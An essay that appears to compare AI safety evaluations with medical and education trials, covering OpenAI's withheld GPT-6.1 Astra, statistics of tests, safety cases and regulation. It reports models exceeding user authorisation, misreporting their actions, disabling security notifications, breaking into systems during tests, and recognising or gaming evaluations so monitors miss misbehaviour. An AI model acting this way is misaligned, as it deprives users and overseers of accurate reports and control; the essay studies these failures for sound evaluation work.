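In September 2026, OpenAI used narrow evidence to hold a model back. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company cancelled a release planned for October because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. The public details come mainly from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

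Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't always report its actions accurately. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. Similarly, Mythos Preview's recklessness usually came from trying too hard to complete a task.

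Two evaluations would be a very weak basis for declaring a model safe, but they can be a good basis for not releasing it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that a test catches only 30% of faulty models and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. A pass lowers the risk from 5% to 3.6%. A failure raises it to

0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 44%.

With a decision threshold of 10%, the developer should hold the model back after a failure, even though the test misses most faulty models.

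This depends on false alarms being rare. If the test wrongly failed 20% of good models, a failure would raise the risk to only 7.3%, and the developer should still release. The harm rate matters too. In Kaur's example with 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.01%, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of elevated risk, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%. At an elevated rate of 1%, one harmful answer lowers the odds, because a model with that rate would typically give about five.

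OpenAI has not said which evaluations the model failed or by how much, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was. The decision to hold it back still looks reasonable, because users lost relatively little. They could keep using the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, and missed only the improvement on it. The faults were also directly relevant to the intended use, since OpenAI had designed the new model to do complex work with less human help. If it gives false accounts of its work, users will find it harder to notice its other mistakes.

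Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for later versions, look for the cause of the problems and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. The training may fix the faults, but it could also teach the model to pass the two evaluations without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping its audits and monitoring out of training and by developing fixes on separate tests. If OpenAI trains the next version on situations very similar to those evaluations, passing them will be much weaker evidence than failing them was.

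## How AI evaluation suites compare with trials in medicine and education

All eight decisions covered more than the evidence behind them did. They differed in what that evidence left out and in how easily anyone could notice and correct a mistake.

| Case | What researchers studied | Decision | Main gap | Could anyone detect and reverse harm? | How the decision has fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
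| Class sizes | Classes of 13 to 17 in Tennessee schools that had room for them | California paid for classes of 20 or fewer | Too few certified teachers and classrooms | Slow to detect and politically hard to reverse | Small, uncertain gains |
| Hormone therapy | Women with an average age of 63 | The FDA put boxed warnings on products used by women of all ages | Few women near menopause | Nobody counted untreated symptoms, but the FDA could change the label | The FDA began removing most of the warnings in 2025 |
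| MDMA-assisted therapy | 194 patients, most of whom could tell what they had taken | The FDA refused approval | The drug's effect apart from patients' expectations | Nobody counts untreated illness, but a new trial could reverse the refusal | Still disputed |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 43,548 people, typically followed for two months | The FDA authorised emergency use from age 16 | Rare side effects and lasting protection | Monitoring found side effects, but nobody can undo an injection | Well, with a later warning about myocarditis |
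| GPT-4o update | Users' approval and standard test scores | OpenAI released it to everyone | Flattery and its effects on users | Obvious flattery within days, slower harm much later | OpenAI withdrew it within a week |
| Claude Opus 4 | Written tests and plans | Anthropic released it with stronger safeguards | Laboratory work | An attack might be the first sign, but Anthropic can adjust the safeguards | Reasonable, though the need remains unproven |
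| Claude Opus 4.6 | Research tasks and the opinions of 16 employees | Anthropic released it and rated the risk from automated research "very low" | Faster research without full automation | Outsiders might not notice a speedup | Outside reviewers accepted the rating but not the argument |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staged tests and employees' own use | Anthropic gave it to a small group of customers | Rare or hidden misbehaviour | Monitoring catches some of it but can't undo damage elsewhere | Nothing has refuted the "very low" risk rating, though Claude models broke into real systems during tests that summer |

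Cautious decisions can also do harm, but the harm is harder to see. A woman who never gets treatment for severe hot flushes doesn't appear in any report of side effects. Similarly, a developer that adds safeguards will hear from some of the researchers it wrongly blocks, but not from those who give up.

### Scores without margins of error

The medical trials reported confidence intervals, so readers could see how uncertain results based on 65 cases of heart disease were. AI researchers often leave them out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al.) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

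Suppose one model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 168. The second model's score is four percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference extends on either side by

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200),

or about 7.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with the second model being 3.5 points worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, points out that missing statistics don't turn every reported difference into noise, but they do leave strong claims without the analysis to support them.

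The choice of questions was often a bigger problem. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from readily available datasets, and another 27% took some. Bean and his co-authors give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it would do with larger numbers.

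These percentages are rough, because reviewers who assessed the same article agreed only moderately. They are also based on academic benchmarks, which may be better or worse than the suites developers run before a release.

According to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail, regardless of how severe a failure is. A model that is rude to 1% of users could then get the same score as one that gives 1% of users instructions for a weapon. The vaccine trial avoided this problem by counting severe cases separately.

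Better statistics can't make up for a poor choice of measure, such as users' approval in the GPT-4o tests. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests that readers of AI evaluations ask what the testers measured and which claims that supports. Batalis asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then lets them choose from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who can't name the capital unaided will pick it from the list, and a multiple-choice test may similarly overstate what a model knows.

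### A product that changes every few months

An AI model can be superseded before a long trial of it finishes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and had a much more capable model, Mythos Preview, within a year, before a two-year trial of Opus 4 could have finished. By contrast, women in 2025 could still get the oestrogen that the Women's Health Initiative had started testing in 1993.

Medicine also has to decide when evidence about one version of a product applies to the next. As the coronavirus mutated, the FDA cleared updated vaccines mainly on evidence about immune responses, without asking for another trial of 40,000 people. That was reasonable because the new versions differed from the old one in a small, known way. AI developers can seldom say this about a new model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*,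 argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, and that they can't reliably forecast what the next model will do.

The same model can seem much more capable with better tools or more attempts. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude on a set of research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same version. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. On one set of cybersecurity tests, outside researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100%. When Google DeepMind recalculated a result to allow for several attempts, the result rose from about 0.15 to 0.72.

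### Tests that anyone can run again

The same speed is AI testing's greatest advantage, since developers can rerun most tests on every new version. Researchers would need to follow some 39,000 women in their fifties for years to find out whether hormones affect their hearts. An automated audit can cover a new model in far less time. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a free tool for such audits and adds 70 scenarios and results for newer models. The UK AI Security Institute has also used the tool. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, which is much easier to arrange than a second drug trial.

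Rerunning an evaluation can show that a new version has become worse at something even though it improved overall. When Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Sonnet 5 through the API, the score for political even-handedness rose from 86.2% to 97.9%. But the new version acknowledged other points of view slightly less often, 41.4% of the time, down from 45.7%. On Anthropic's website, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness, it acknowledged them more often, 60.2% of the time, up from 52.9%. A company that tested only one setting and applied the result to the other would have been wrong about whether this behavior had become more common.

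AI testers can also compare different models from the same starting point, which doctors can't do with treatments because a patient can't go back and try the alternative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point.

AI testers can also keep complete records. The MDMA researchers never systematically recorded euphoria, so the FDA could not recover it later. Anthropic, by contrast, could search its old test records for break-ins after OpenAI disclosed its own. Such records cover what the model wrote and did, but not what a user did after closing the conversation.

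Repeating an AI evaluation can't remove a flaw in the test, just as a larger MDMA trial couldn't have removed the effect of patients' expectations. Easy repetition also helps developers keep adjusting a model until it passes.

### A product that can react to the test

People in trials often change their behaviour because someone is studying them. Patients hope the treatment will work, and teachers may try harder. A drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as at home, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

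Models don't always behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to check, which it calls metagaming, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

Tests can therefore rank models correctly even when the rates they measure are wrong. Suppose two models take forbidden actions in 2% and 1% of tests, but in only 0.2% and 0.1% of real tasks. The tests correctly identify the safer model, but they can't be used to decide whether either model meets a limit of 0.5%, because both exceed it in tests and stay under it in real tasks. Such tests best support the claim, which developers often make, that a model is safer than the previous one. Whether it is safe enough to release depends on how often it takes forbidden actions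 in real tasks.

### The developer as examiner and judge

Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products. Pfizer tested its vaccine and Lykos tested its MDMA treatment, but in both cases the FDA examined the data, consulted outside advisers in public and made the decision. In the four AI cases, the developer chose the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to do. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. California likewise chose its own class-size policy, and the official evaluation came afterwards.

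AI companies have started to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports continuing doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

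Giving evaluators more access doesn't give them a say in deployment decisions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers largely disregard the findings when deciding whether to deploy a model.

Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning sign. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nonetheless judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the relevant threshold, and nobody outside the company could overrule that judgment. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close. An estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 can't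 establish that the true figure is below 2, so thezvi has good reason to doubt Anthropic's confidence.

### After release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor it more closely than any regulator can monitor a drug. It may be able to examine every conversation and switch the model off, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI also monitors its own staff's use. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them.

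OpenAI acknowledges several limits to this monitoring. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block harmful actions also hide what the model would have done without them. Researchers at an AI company also use models differently from the public.

AI developers can have less information about harms that develop slowly than the FDA had about the vaccine. Vaccination providers had to report serious illnesses whether or not they suspected the vaccine was the cause, but a doctor treating someone in a mental health crisis may not know about the patient's conversations with a chatbot. A developer also loses its comparison group when it gives every user the new version at once, just as California lost its comparison group when nearly every class became small. The developer could keep some users on the old version for longer to preserve the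 comparison.

### Results without an argument

Before it saw the vaccine results, the FDA said it wanted an efficacy of at least 50%. AI developers seldom publish such a definite standard. Stein-Perlman examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025, and his main complaint was that the companies did not explain why their results meant the models were safe.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for its model o3. The model nearly saturated the first and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only close to its threshold for high risk, but didn't say how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no human scores for comparison. The model's cybersecurity results looked low enough to be reassuring, but Google DeepMind gave no threshold for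 those either.

A developer could argue that the FDA had an easier task. The vaccine trial counted cases of COVID-19, the disease the vaccine was meant to prevent, so a threshold of 50% had an obvious meaning. A score on a virology exam is several steps away from an attack, and no one knows which score corresponds to a serious danger. But this uncertainty is a reason to explain the judgement in more detail. If a developer can't say which result would have led it to add safeguards or delay a release, readers can't tell whether the test influenced the decision.

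The complaint still applied in late 2026. On the biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, experts estimated that reproducing the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's next biology threshold, but wanted to know how high a number would have meant it had.

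### Anthropic's advice on better tests

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many evaluation suites were limited as indicators of safety. The company's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" and gives more detailed advice on how to design, run and report a test.

Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, lists three steps that the company puts first:

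1. Define what the evaluation should measure before running it.
2. Check AI graders against human judgement.
3. Report uncertainty, so that readers can tell an improvement from noise.

The first step would have improved Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, where the lowest answer covered every probability below 50%. The third step addresses what Bean and his co-authors found.

The second is necessary because developers now rely on AI models to grade many of the answers. These graders may give higher scores to long answers, or to answers from the same company's models. They may also pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. Business Standard describes an Anthropic benchmark in which an AI model judging safety research proposals agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. Judging a proposal is probably harder than spotting a dangerous instruction, so that figure may not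 apply to ordinary grading.

Anthropic also warns against treating refusals as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a refusal test but fail people who need help. The company recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

Another recommendation is to test whole conversations. In Anthropic's example, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a widowed relative find a partner with money, and each question seems harmless by itself. Anthropic fails the model if any reply is inappropriate, which is a much stricter standard than judging each reply separately. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with ten replies would have about an 18% chance of failing (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Gradual pressure from the user could make the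 true chance higher.

Anthropic separately advises testers to match how they access the model, and the environment it runs in, to the risk they are making claims about. The results for Sonnet 5.5 show why this is good advice. These recommendations would all make individual tests sounder or less narrow, but a developer would still have to decide how good the results need to be.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, along with the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim.

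A developer might claim that its staff can safely use a model on internal code. It could cite audits to show that the model has no tendency to sabotage work, and trials of its monitoring system to show that monitoring would catch sabotage if it happened. A critic could then challenge one of these claims without having to dispute the whole argument.

Developers have an incentive to leave weak assumptions unstated. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that safety cases built on AI evaluations depend on assumptions about the scope and limits of testing that may not have been examined properly, and that developers should be required to state and defend them. Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's claims. METR (2026) did something close to this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR agreed that the risk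 of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it suspected that testers had missed some similar misbehaviour, and it asked for more work on evaluation awareness.

Combining evidence in this way helps most when the pieces have different weaknesses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and that two tests each catch 70% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. If the tests miss models for unrelated reasons, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of misaligned models will pass both. Two clean results then lower the risk to

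0.05 × 0.09 / (0.05 × 0.09 + 0.95) = 0.5%.

Now suppose that both tests miss the same models, the 30% that recognise a staged scenario. The second test then adds nothing, so the risk after two clean results is still 1.6%, and a third staged test would not lower it. But if monitoring of real work would catch half of the models that recognise staged tests, finding nothing during monitoring would lower the risk to 0.8%. With a decision threshold of 1%, the developer could go ahead only after the monitoring had found nothing.

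Studies that agree may share a weakness. More than 40 observational studies supported hormone therapy, but healthy-user bias could affect every one of them, and a single randomised trial was enough to undermine the case for using the therapy for prevention. The evidence on class sizes is less vulnerable to this problem because it is more varied. Tennessee's trial and Jepsen and Rivkin's study of California had different weaknesses, and both found that smaller classes helped, so a shared flaw is less likely to explain both results.

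OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence about alignment: fixed tests, observations from training and use, and AI auditors that search for ways to make a model misbehave. It plans to make the auditors' findings a core part of its safety cases. These sources overlap less than three sets of written questions would, but they are not independent. OpenAI acknowledges that replaying real conversations with simulated tools has the same problem as fixed tests, because a model may detect that the tools' responses are artificial. Observing a model doing real work avoids this problem but may miss rare failures.

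Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic intends to keep parallel lines of argument because models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. In a good safety case, the developer would state which of these arguments would fail together if that were true.

### What the law requires

| | New drugs in the United States | The most capable general-purpose AI models in the EU | Large developers' frontier models in California |
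|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | Adequate and well-controlled trials | Model evaluations, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and a risk assessment | A published summary of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Who judges whether it is enough | The FDA | The developer first, with the European Commission able to step in | The developer |
| Official approval before release | Required | Not required | Not required |

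Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice described earlier gives them one way to show that they comply, but leaves each developer to define which risks are acceptable. The Commission can demand more information, impose fines and seek a model's withdrawal, but developers don't need its permission to release a model.

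California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum safety standard that the results must meet. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

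Federal law could replace some of these rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill by Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would also make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a release.

The EU and California both rely mainly on process regulation, which Casper and his co-authors considered the easiest kind to justify on limited evidence. Their AI laws require far more than California required of itself in 1996, when it could spend a billion dollars on smaller classes without running a trial, but far less than American drug law, which allowed the FDA to refuse MDMA-assisted therapy because the company had not proved its case.

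The FDA has lowered the amount of evidence it normally expects. On 18 February 2026, its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then a senior official, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the default for new products would be "one adequate and well-controlled study, combined with confirmatory evidence", rather than the two such trials the agency had usually asked for. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, so the new default did not change the law. BioPharma Dive notes that many recent drugs had already reached the market with only one pivotal (main) trial supporting their approval.

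Public Citizen objected that the officials gave no evidence for their prediction of a surge in drug development. Former FDA officials were also concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. Dropping the second trial therefore removes a lot of protection against flukes, but much less against design flaws, which a second trial may repeat, as the second MDMA trial did. Confirmatory evidence of a different kind, such as data on how a drug works in the body, could sometimes be more useful than a second trial with the same weakness, depending on how strictly the FDA judges that evidence.
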